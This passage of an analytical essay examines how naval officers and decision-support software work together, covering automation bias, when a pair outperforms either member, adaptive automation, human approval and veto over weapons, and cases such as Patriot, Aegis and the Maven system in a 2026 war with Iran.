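The studies of the pilots and of the simulated targeting task are therefore better evidence about the effects of bad advice, while the meta-analysis is better evidence about the effects of losing the system. All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning think the selection of studies was reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict performance in any fairly complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather learn from studies of complex systems themselves.

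### Finding the point where the better choice changes

Suppose a watch team can have either an evidence display or a recommendation. When the software is right, the team makes a mistake in 10% of decisions with the evidence and 5% with the recommendation. When the software is wrong, the figures are 30% and 50%. These rates are invented, but they follow the general pattern of the experiments.

Let r be the probability that the software is right. Count a mistake made when the software is right as a loss of 1, and a mistake made when it is wrong as a loss of k. The second kind may well be worse, because software tends to fail in unusual cases, such as a friendly jet that looks like a missile. The expected loss per decision is

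evidence: 0.10r + 0.30k(1 − r)

recommendation: 0.05r + 0.50k(1 − r)

Over 100 decisions, that comes to:

| Software right | Evidence, k = 1 | Recommendation, k = 1 | Evidence, k = 5 | Recommendation, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16.0 | 18.5 | 52.0 | 78.5 |
| 80% | 14.0 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| 90% | 12.0 | 9.5 | 24.0 | 29.5 |
| 98% | 10.4 | 5.9 | 12.8 | 9.9 |

The two aids are equally good when

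r = 4k / (4k + 1)

If all mistakes are equally harmful, recommending an action is better than showing evidence once the software is right more than 80% of the time. If mistakes made when the advice is wrong are five times as harmful as other mistakes, the software has to be right more than 95% of the time, and if they are twenty times as harmful, about 99%.

If a recommendation is faster, the break-even point falls, but by less as k rises. When the time saved is worth 0.05 per decision, the break-even point falls from 80% to 60% for a k of 1 and from 95% to about 90% for a k of 5. For a k of 20, it is still almost 98%. Saving a few seconds is a good reason to recommend which of two suitable missiles to use, but a poor reason to recommend firing at an aircraft that might be friendly, unless those seconds are likely to save the ship.

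The reliability in this formula must be the software's reliability in the present situation. Software that is right in 98% of ordinary encounters might be right in only 60% when the ship's IFF is failing, as it was on *Gettysburg*. With k at 5, a recommendation is better than evidence alone in ordinary encounters but much worse when the IFF is failing. A ship could therefore withdraw recommendations whenever its equipment is unreliable and leave the evidence on the screen. Crews would have to practise the change, because losing a familiar aid in the middle of a battle is the sort of breakdown that Onnasch and colleagues studied.

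### Do explanations help?

Designers often hope that explaining a recommendation will reduce its drawbacks while keeping its speed. The largest military test is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

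More detailed information narrowed the gap between human and machine sources. Shereshevsky says that it eliminated the gap, but according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, the gap only shrank and the explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. Greater willingness to approve a machine's targets is an improvement only if the targets are right. An explanation that raised approval of good and bad recommendations equally would also remove the aversion to machine sources, and could lead to needless deaths.

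The experiments also can't reproduce a real campaign. Another passage from the study, quoted by a reader beneath Schneier's post, mentions reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. People who hesitate over one strike in an experiment might behave differently after approving dozens in a day.

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to know whether people change their minds in the right cases. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a useful way to measure this among people guarding drones against hacking. The study records each operator's decision before and after they use the interface, then measures how often operators who were wrong adopt correct advice and how often operators who were right resist incorrect advice.

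For example, suppose an officer and the software disagree in 200 cases, and the software is right in 140 and the officer in 60. Without explanations, officers accept the software's answer in 70 of the 140 and 20 of the 60, so they end up wrong 90 times. With explanations, they accept it in 98 and 36, and end up wrong 78 times. Explanations reduce total errors but raise the number of times officers abandon a correct view from 20 to 36. If rejecting a correct answer from the software does one unit of harm and abandoning a correct view does five, total harm rises from 170 to 222 units.

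Asking people whether they like an aid doesn't show how well they perform with it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through narrated medical emergencies with no AI, with an AI summary of the information, or with the summary and recommendations. They ranked both aids as more effective than no AI, and more of them preferred having the recommendations to having no AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues for measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as opinions. Its first experiment presents the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, so researchers can tell which of them changed a decision. The paper also concludes that the best support depends on the task, so an aid that works in medicine may not work in an operations room.

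Very little research on AI explanations tests them on people, as *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found. A navy buying an "explainable" product should ask for results from such a test, preferably one in which the software was sometimes wrong.

Explanations may work better when people have to think about them than when they can simply read them. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries for shoppers, cites work by Li and colleagues in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. On a ship, the software might prompt the officer to name the single fact that would most weaken the case for firing. That might take ten seconds, which a watch team has when an aircraft is four minutes away but may not have when a missile is close.

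### Confidence, and who answers first

A confidence display is quicker to read than an explanation. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators tended to treat all probabilities alike when the screen did not show the uncertainty explicitly. *First Impressions* also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that a confidence score could help people match their trust to the model's accuracy when estimating house prices. The score must be calibrated for this to work.

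Navies can also have officers record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. This gives them a reason to look at the evidence and leaves a record that investigators can compare with the final decision.

People still move toward a machine's advice after making their own estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' unaided estimates with the ones they gave after seeing an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate, so an expert who first estimated 30 and then saw an AI estimate of 50 would typically end up near 40. They relied on the AI more under time pressure.

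Moving halfway toward the software's answer can be reasonable, because the average of two equally accurate advisers' estimates is usually better than either alone if their errors are unrelated. It is a poor policy when one adviser is much worse, and haste by itself doesn't make the software more accurate. Some naval decisions, such as whether to fire a missile, also don't allow a compromise.

Asking first can also backfire because an officer who has announced that an aircraft is an F-14 may defend the claim instead of reconsidering it. A private answer would probably be safer than one spoken to the whole room, and "unsure" should be an acceptable answer. In the operations room, the officer may have time only for one tap on "threat", "not a threat" or "unsure".

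The effort it takes to reject a recommendation also matters. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), on automated merchant and other ships, cites a navigation simulation whose lessons included making alternatives easy to carry out. If accepting the recommended missile takes one press and choosing another takes six, the interface favours the recommendation before the officer has judged it.

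### Trained crews and newer software

Students with 90 minutes of training may differ greatly from tactical action officers with years of experience. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that experts avoided the trade-off, but only three of their 18 experiments used experts. Experience could help officers spot bad advice, or make them quicker to accept advice that fits a familiar pattern. In the icing study, wrong information nearly tripled the stall rate even though the pilots were professionals.

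Officers may also ignore the aid. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that participants did not always give weight to the data from a decision-support system. Designers therefore can't assume that showing more evidence will make an officer better informed.

The software in the older experiments was often much less reliable than a navy would now accept. An aid that is right 70% of the time is poor by today's standards, and better software could pass the break-even point for many tasks. But reliability here has to mean how often the software recommends the best action. Assessors judged 97% of the best DASH tool's plans viable, which does not show how often it recommended the best plan.

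Language models are also harder to classify as aids that show evidence or aids that recommend actions, because an officer can ask the same model for both. A six-sentence summary of forty intelligence reports looks like a status display, but the model has selected which facts the officer will see. If the model then writes an explanation of that selection, the explanation may not describe how the selection was made. Staff can check part of this by requiring a source link for every sentence and a list of the reports left out, but someone on watch would still have to open a few of the omitted reports.

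## When a person and a machine do better together

An officer who checks a machine's advice will catch some of its mistakes, but will also sometimes overrule it when it was right. Complementarity means that the two together do better than either would alone. Navies usually apply a weaker test, which is whether officers make fewer mistakes with a new aid than without it. An aid can pass that test even when the software might have done better still with nobody checking it.

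### Counting rescues and spoiled answers

Suppose software labels each contact "threat" or "not a threat" and is right 90% of the time, and an officer accepts or reverses each label. Over 1,000 contacts, the software gets 900 right, and the officer wrongly reverses 5% of those, or 45. The software gets 100 wrong, and the officer corrects 30% of those, or 30. Together they are right 88.5% of the time, which is worse than the software alone. If the officer corrected 60% of the software's errors, they would be right 91.5% of the time.

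In general, let r be the share of labels the software gets right, a the share of correct labels the officer accepts, and c the share of wrong labels the officer catches. Then

accuracy of the pair = ra + (1 − r)c

and this is greater than r when

c > (1 − a) × r / (1 − r)

With r at 0.9 and a at 0.95, the officer has to catch more than 45% of the errors. Put more simply, more than half of the officer's reversals must be right. In the first case 30 of 75 were right, and in the second 60 of 105 were. A ship's crew could keep this count for contacts whose identity they later learn.

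The condition becomes harder to meet as software improves. When the software is right 98% of the time, an officer who rejects 5% of its correct labels makes the pair less accurate than the software alone, even if the officer catches every error. The pair also has to be more accurate than the officer alone. If the officer would be right 93% of the time alone, a pair that is right 91.5% of the time does worse than the officer, even if it beats the software.

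All this assumes there are only two possible labels, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. If the options are fighter, airliner, patrol aircraft and missile, the officer may reject one wrong label and pick another. An officer who catches 60% of the errors but picks the right replacement only 70% of the time correctly relabels 42 contacts instead of 60. The pair is then right 89.7% of the time, slightly less often than the software alone.

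The formula also counts all mistakes equally. In the first example, the officer corrected the labels on 30 contacts and introduced errors on 45. If every correction saved a friendly aircraft and every new error led to one extra radio call, the ship should keep the officer despite the lower accuracy.

### What the experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks varied, they divided each difference in average performance by the spread in the scores (Hedges' g, on which 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one). The pairs did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever member was better alone by 0.23.

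Much depended on which member was better. When people were better than the AI, the pair usually beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one group of experiments, with the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI, show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
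| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the software. That is a guess, but it is consistent with the formula above. The better the software is, the more selective an officer has to be when overruling it. Someone whose accuracy is close to chance, as people's was with the hotel reviews, can't be very selective.

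The type of task mattered too. Pairing reduced performance when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and seemed to improve it when the task was to produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The second estimate comes from only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero. Identifying a track means choosing from a fixed set, while drafting a course of action is open-ended, so these results are slightly more encouraging for a fleet headquarters than for an operations room.

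Those experiments mostly used an older kind of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covered 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better member alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced.

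Both analyses compare the pair with whichever member turned out to be better, but a navy has to guess in advance which that will be, so they don't show that it should remove the weaker member everywhere. The guess is easy for matching radar reports to tracks, where asking an operator to approve every match would probably lower accuracy. It is much harder for identifying a contact on a night when the IFF keeps failing, because the software may be the better member at first and the worse one a few hours later.

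### Splitting the work instead of checking it

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work in advance. They showed a small average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (+0.22), but it was too uncertain to rely on. The 2026 update found better results, on both comparisons, where people and AI divided the labour. This is the most direct support so far for letting machines sense and forecast while people frame. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, since experiments that divided the labour may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show which division is best.

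A team can also divide the work by case instead of by stage. In one of the three experiments, by Hemmer and colleagues, software learned both to classify images and to predict how well a person would do on each. It classified the images on which it predicted it would do better than the person, and passed the rest to the person. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

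A warship could do something similar. Say 80 of 100 contacts are routine and 20 are ambiguous, with these invented rates of correct identification:

| | Routine | Ambiguous | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 98% | 60% | 90.4 |
| Officer alone | 90% | 80% | 88.0 |
| Software takes routine, officer takes ambiguous | 98% | 80% | 94.4 |

This arrangement doesn't require the officer or the software to catch the other's errors, but it does depend on the software sorting contacts correctly. If the software wrongly keeps a quarter of the ambiguous contacts, the total falls to 93.4, which is still good. The dangerous contacts are those that only appear routine, because no officer will look at them. For example, if a friendly jet's IFF reply doesn't get through during a missile attack, the software may classify the jet as an ordinary missile.

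### Trusting too much and too little

When officers do check the software, they can go wrong in two ways. Automation bias, or relying on the software too much, lowers the share of errors they catch (c in the formula). Algorithm aversion, or rejecting output that is accurate enough to use, lowers a. A navy that tries to reduce only one of these tendencies may increase the other.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that their adviser had been extensively tested, and others that testing was still under way. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice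 was right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with a little more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as aversion among beginners, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgment among people who know a lot. The overconfidence explanation is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and these percentages don't measure whether people were right to change their answers.

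#### Cadets and the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The fairest comparison uses only the easier pictures on which the AI was wrong, because a careful look could have revealed the error. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a half-tested one, while the young members of the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

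Both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials with AI advice. This figure means very little. The advice was right in only about half of those trials, so about nine in ten trials with correct advice must have counted as "aversion". The measure appears to include everyone who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say it can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. They also cite the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner, but it had made no such identification.

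The result on automation bias is more reliable, although its cause is uncertain. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing on a two-way choice. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take a well-tested machine's advice. But practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice, so skill may not explain the gap between the groups. Army training might explain it, or the cadets' additional exposure to AI, since they took the survey three years after the public did in 2022.

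The test also differed from a watch at sea in several ways. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. They were future army officers, aged about 22, who worked alone on a survey that took around 12 minutes. They had a few seconds for each picture, but didn't have to deal with a second aircraft, shouting or an incoming missile. Nobody told them how often the adviser was right, whereas a crew that has worked with a system for months will have some idea. The survey also couldn't test errors of omission, in which an operator does nothing, perhaps about an incoming missile, because the machine raised no alarm.

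### The trouble with a very good aid

Better software doesn't eliminate automation bias, and may increase it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because an operator who checks 200 labels and finds nothing wrong comes to see checking as a waste of time.

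It would be a mistake to conclude that navies should prefer worse software. Compare a crew that checks (accepting 95% of correct labels and catching 60% of wrong ones) with a crew that trusts (accepting 99% and catching 20%):

| Software right | Crew that checks | Crew that trusts |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 75.3% |

On a normal night the trusting crew does better, because the checking crew keeps changing correct labels to wrong ones. When a fault cuts the software's accuracy to 70%, the trusting crew does much worse. The right habit depends on the condition of the equipment, so the crew has to know that condition, and the watch on *Gettysburg* did not. Drills with known faults would help, because crews would see the software's errors more often than they do in ordinary service.

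In a few tasks, a person does best by leaving the controls to the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot watches and remains responsible. Kahn argues from such cases that putting a person in front of a machine does not in itself provide protection, and the arithmetic supports this. But a catapult launch is the same problem repeated thousands of times, with a result everyone can see within seconds. Judging an adversary's intent involves far less repetition, and officers seldom find out so quickly or clearly whether they were right.

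### Losing the skill

Officers who leave a task to software may get worse at doing it, and probably at checking it too. In the first example, if the share of software errors the officer caught fell from 60% to 40% over a year or two, the pair's accuracy would drop from 91.5% to 89.5%, below that of the software alone. The officer's checks would then be reducing accuracy, and the display would not show the change.

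We don't know how fast naval officers lose skills when they work with AI. The pooled experiments on automation failures suggest a loss, but a laboratory session is a poor guide to a three-year tour. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates don't show how working with AI affects whether people learn or retain skills. The case for skill loss at sea therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and some indirect evidence.

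The value of practising without the aid depends on how often the aid is unavailable. Assume that without it, a practised officer is right 85% of the time and an unpractised one 70%, and that both reach 91.5% with it. If the aid is unavailable in 5% of encounters, practice raises overall accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points, and a busy captain might reasonably skip it. But an enemy who jams links will choose when to do so, and the aid may be missing more often in the encounters that matter. If it is missing in half of them, practice raises accuracy in those encounters by 7.5 points.

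In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick argues from the viewpoint of a destroyer's executive officer, the second in command, that AI should run on the ship's own hardware. A ship can lose its links through jamming, a broken part or the position of a satellite, or because it has stopped transmitting to stay hidden. He calls cloud-based AI "a peacetime tool wearing a warfighting costume". He also asks whether losing the AI in a serious fight would create a weakness the crew had never trained for. That is a good question, though the article, from July 2026, is an opinion piece without measurements.

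Software that runs aboard the ship still works when the link is lost, but it may be using an hour-old picture of what other ships can see. Crews therefore need practice with a blank screen and with one that looks normal but is out of date, and the second drill is probably harder to run well. Crews can also find out whether officers are getting worse by repeating much the same scenario without the aid every few months and recording the time taken and the errors.

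All this takes hours that crews don't have. Babick describes watchstanders working six hours on and six off for weeks. Some older evidence suggests that planners overlooked these demands. CNA's *Addressing AI's Operational Challenges*, a 2021 review by a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that the Navy Department's strategy documents did not adequately cover the people and training that AI would require.

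### Shifting the work with the load

With adaptive allocation, software takes over more of the work when officers are overloaded and returns it when things calm down, which should also keep them in practice. This suits both quiet nights and battles better than a fixed division of labour. Dutch researchers developed one of the most detailed naval versions in the 2000s.

Their design divides the work by track. The officer and the software each keep their own record of what every contact is, and the system compares the two. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe four settings:

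| Setting | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its own view if the officer asks |
| Consent | Also points out where the two views differ |
| Veto | Acts, and tells the officer, who can intervene |
| System | Takes over the task entirely |

The software should step in for two reasons. One is a single contact that nobody has dealt with in time, such as a hostile missile not engaged by a certain distance, or an aircraft still unidentified when it crosses a safety line around the ship. The other is general overload, which is much harder to detect.

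De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, tried using response times to decide when an officer needed help. Using data from a trial with eight Dutch warfare officers, they worked out how long an officer normally took to answer a prompt. For one officer the average was 32.9 seconds and the margin 3 seconds, so any response slower than 35.9 seconds would bring help. In one scenario, seven of 21 responses were slower than that. Prompts were also rare, which left long stretches when the software had nothing to measure. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that response times alone were not enough.

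Another problem is that the margin was the standard error of the average, which shrinks as data accumulate. With four times as many responses it would be about 1.5 seconds, and with enough of them almost any slower-than-average answer would count as overload. A margin based on how much individual response times vary would avoid this.

Their later design adds the number of tracks and the share that are unknown, suspect or hostile. To check that these affect workload, they had 18 students handle 9, 19 or 34 tracks on a simplified naval console. The students rated their own workload higher with each increase in tracks.

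Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes, some involving conventional warfare and others smuggling with a possible terrorist attack. They answered prompts more slowly and left more contacts waiting in the smuggling scenarios, which had more ambiguous tracks. Yet they rated the workload about the same in both types, because they had kept it comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and leaving the other contacts unidentified. One admitted that he should have rated his workload at the maximum for much of the time, because he hadn't finished the work.

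This finding is useful to any navy that plans to ask officers whether an aid has reduced their workload, because officers may honestly say they are coping while the list of unidentified aircraft grows.

Unanswered prompts can mislead too. The warfare officers left more of them waiting than their assistants did, apparently because they had been trained to concentrate on dangerous contacts and leave the easy ones to somebody else. Software could wrongly classify this sensible choice as overload. The design also treats growing disagreement between officer and machine as a sign that the officer is struggling, which could lead to a worse error. On a ship with faulty IFF, the disagreement might grow because the machine is wrong, and the software would then take authority away from the officer, who was right. The software should check its own sensors before it assesses the officer.

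*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, published in 2010, reports a trial with eight naval officers in a realistic simulator that compared the full adaptive system with a non-adaptive one. The adaptive system improved efficiency by 60% overall and by 65% in the more complicated scenarios, with no harmful side effects. Higher efficiency doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy, though, and eight officers are too few to reveal a rare and serious mistake, such as two people each believing that the other, or the machine, is handling a particular track. The trial shows that officers can do better with adaptive help, but not whether officers and software together do better than the software alone.

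### What naval trials have left out

None of the published results from the TADMUS, Intelligent Ship and DASH trials gives scores for officers alone, software alone and the two together on the same naval problems, so none can show that the two together do better than either alone.

In 2022 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, listed 57 research objectives for teams of people and AI. That was far more than the Navy could pursue, so 23 scientists and sailors met at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific and chose five priorities. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (Wong, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The two most urgent priorities were ways to measure how well such a team performs and testbeds for trying it out. How people and AI should share tasks ranked below these. Wong and colleagues also note that sailors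 have rejected earlier systems that were hard to use or didn't seem to help the mission, so a good laboratory score wouldn't be enough to get a new system accepted.

A useful trial would give experienced watch teams the same contacts with and without the aid, and record what the software would have done by itself. It would include nights when the sensors fail without warning, and bring the same crews back months later to work unaided. It would also have to be large. In the example with 60 rescues and 45 spoiled answers, the pair got 15 more contacts right out of 1,000 than the software would have alone. If the officer's reversals were no better than coin tosses, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. The trial would need roughly 2,000 contacts to make us reasonably sure that the officer was helping, and more if the same few crews supplied them all.

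Simulators make it affordable to test how people and machines work together. MARIN (2026), a Dutch maritime research institute, already uses one to try out ways of organising the operators who would control uncrewed missile carriers alongside crewed ships. In a simulator, researchers know what every contact is, which a crew at sea may never learn. Judgements of a contact's intent are harder to score, because the only right answer available is the one the scenario's writer had in mind.

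## Speed, delegation and the power to stop the machine

A simulator can show whether an officer's checks improve on the software's answers, but in combat the officer also needs time to make the check and some way to act on it. A navy can give people control over a weapon in three ways. With approval, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the weapon fires only if a person agrees. With a veto, level 6, it fires unless a person objects. With advance limits, people decide where, when and against what the weapon may fire, and it then acts by itself within those limits.

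Military writers describe people who approve a machine's actions as "in the loop" and people who can veto them as "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's three similar categories of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can choose its own targets while a person watches and can intervene. An autonomous weapon needs no further human input after an operator activates it.

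### What each kind of control needs

| Control | If nobody responds | What people need for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The weapon doesn't fire | Time for a proper check, access to the evidence, and freedom to refuse |
| Veto | The weapon fires | Early notice, someone watching, and a stop control that works in time |
| Advance limits | The weapon fires if its conditions are met | Foresight, sensors that can recognise the limits, and an expiry time |

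Simple arithmetic can reveal when approval has become a formality. If k teams have time T, and a proper check takes time h, they can properly check

N = kT / h

targets. Beyond that number, they must be approving some targets without a proper check, whatever the paperwork shows. For a veto, the time to notice a problem, understand it and stop the weapon has to be shorter than the time before the weapon strikes.

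Limits set in advance take no time during the battle, but software can apply only limits that its sensors can measure. The aim "don't fire on airliners" therefore has to be turned into a limit such as "don't fire on an aircraft that is inside an airway, above 10,000 feet and sending a civil code." That limit would have covered Iran Air Flight 655 by the time *Vincennes* fired, but it would also protect an attacker who imitated an airliner.

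### A missile attack at sea

Suppose a ship detects a sea-skimming missile 15 nautical miles away, approaching at 600 knots. The missile will hit in 90 seconds. If the ship needs 15 seconds to form a reliable track and must launch its interceptor within 60 seconds of first detection, 45 seconds remain for a decision.

If a proper check takes 30 seconds, an officer can check one missile and approve the shot, but checking four that arrive together would take two minutes. The officer could approve all four shots as a group, but if the software had wrongly included a friendly jet in that group, the jet would be a target too.

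With a veto, the software prepares to fire at all four and the officer spends the 45 seconds looking for any contact that isn't a missile. This is a better use of the time, and an officer who freezes doesn't lose the ship. But if the ship's IFF has failed, a friendly jet may look just like the missiles, and the officer has no grounds for a veto. The officer also has to be quick. On *Gettysburg*, the battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes, about three times as long as this whole attack.

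Limits set in advance are the only option here that gives people more than a minute to think. Before entering the area, the captain could authorize automatic fire for the next four hours at contacts that are below 100 feet, faster than 500 knots, closing on the ship and outside the carrier's landing routes. The captain could spend an hour on these conditions and ask the carrier where its jets will be. Someone would have to revise the conditions whenever the jets received new tasks, and the authorization should lapse if the radar or IFF became unreliable. The officer on watch could also keep a veto, mainly for situations nobody foresaw.

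### A fleet staff's strike plan

Suppose a fleet staff has two days to approve 200 targets ashore. A team needs 45 minutes per target to confirm what is there now, who is nearby and whether the planned weapon is suitable. Four teams working 16 hours a day can check about 170. The staff can add a fifth team, delay the strike by half a day or drop 30 targets, but a ship under missile attack has no comparable choices.

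Requiring approval suits this work because missing a deadline usually does little harm. If nobody reviews target 150 in time, the strike is put off until the next day. If the staff had only a veto, a lawyer who had not reviewed target 150 by the deadline would in effect have approved it.

A veto is still useful after launch. A Tomahawk flying at about 480 knots takes just over an hour to cover 500 nautical miles, and a controller can redirect it on the way. That is ample time to stop a mistaken strike if whoever learns of the mistake can reach the controller.

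Limits set in advance can keep bad targets from reaching the reviewers. A staff could forbid attacks on listed hospitals and schools, or reject any target that nobody has compared with a recent image. These rules would reduce the reviewers' work, but someone would still have to check for schools that aren't on the list.

### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army has used Patriot and the US Navy has used Aegis, two air-defence systems with very similar automation. In both systems, operators can identify tracks by hand or have the software do it. The software can then pick out threats and leave the firing to a person, or fire at whatever meets set conditions unless a person stops it.

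Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time for decisions. Critics thought Patriot training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgment. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training also placed the responsibility firmly on them.

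During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. The operators could have refused, but according to Kahn and colleagues, they had learned to fire early and trust the system from the default setting, the drills and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War.

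The Army had prepared its crews mainly for missiles, although friendly aircraft were far more common. Firing automatically by default makes sense against an object on a ballistic path. A navy or army could keep that default for missiles and require approval before firing at anything that might be an aircraft, although this helps only when the software can tell the two apart.

The Navy's approach didn't prevent disasters either. Kahn and colleagues use the *Vincennes*, whose crew misread good data from the machine, as their counterexample. The *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet a month after their paper appeared.

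They also quote a 1991 Navy training manual, which warned sailors that the IFF might well be faulty. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Crews therefore had to treat a missing reply from unreliable equipment as strong evidence of an enemy. Sailors who distrust a machine may still fire too readily if their instructions tell them to treat an uncertain contact as a threat.

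The comparison can't show how much training or doctrine mattered. Patriot crews worked on land with many friendly aircraft overhead, while Aegis ships had larger teams and faced a different mix of threats. The evidence is also limited to decades-old documents and a few accidents. A fair comparison would count the friendly aircraft each system tracked and the times its crews nearly fired on one. Kahn and colleagues conclude only that an organisation's choices affect how far its people trust the machine, and that both services' approaches carried risks.

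### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

American forces used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets and weapons in the war that began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) relies mostly on public statements by the system's users. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven also generated plans for the strikes, with attack routes and munitions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI tools let his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. Neither statement, as Klare quotes it, includes an error rate.

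The speed of the campaign is better documented. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel without a break could have spent at most about 14 minutes on each target, on average, during those 24 hours. This calculation doesn't show how anyone actually reviewed the targets. Staff had prepared target lists before the war, so some targets may have received hours of study and others hardly any.

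The White House said the military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. At that average pace, ten teams working around the clock would have had about 42 minutes for each target. The White House maintained that every one was a legitimate military target, although *The New York Times* and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian sites. Even one mistake in every 1,000 targets would mean 13 wrong targets.

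In earlier conflicts, staffs took hours to draw up lists of proposed targets and check how well each suited the operation's aims. People involved in a Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. A staff could spend the hours saved on closer checks, but in this case, officials said, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets.

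### The school at Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Klare puts the total above 170.

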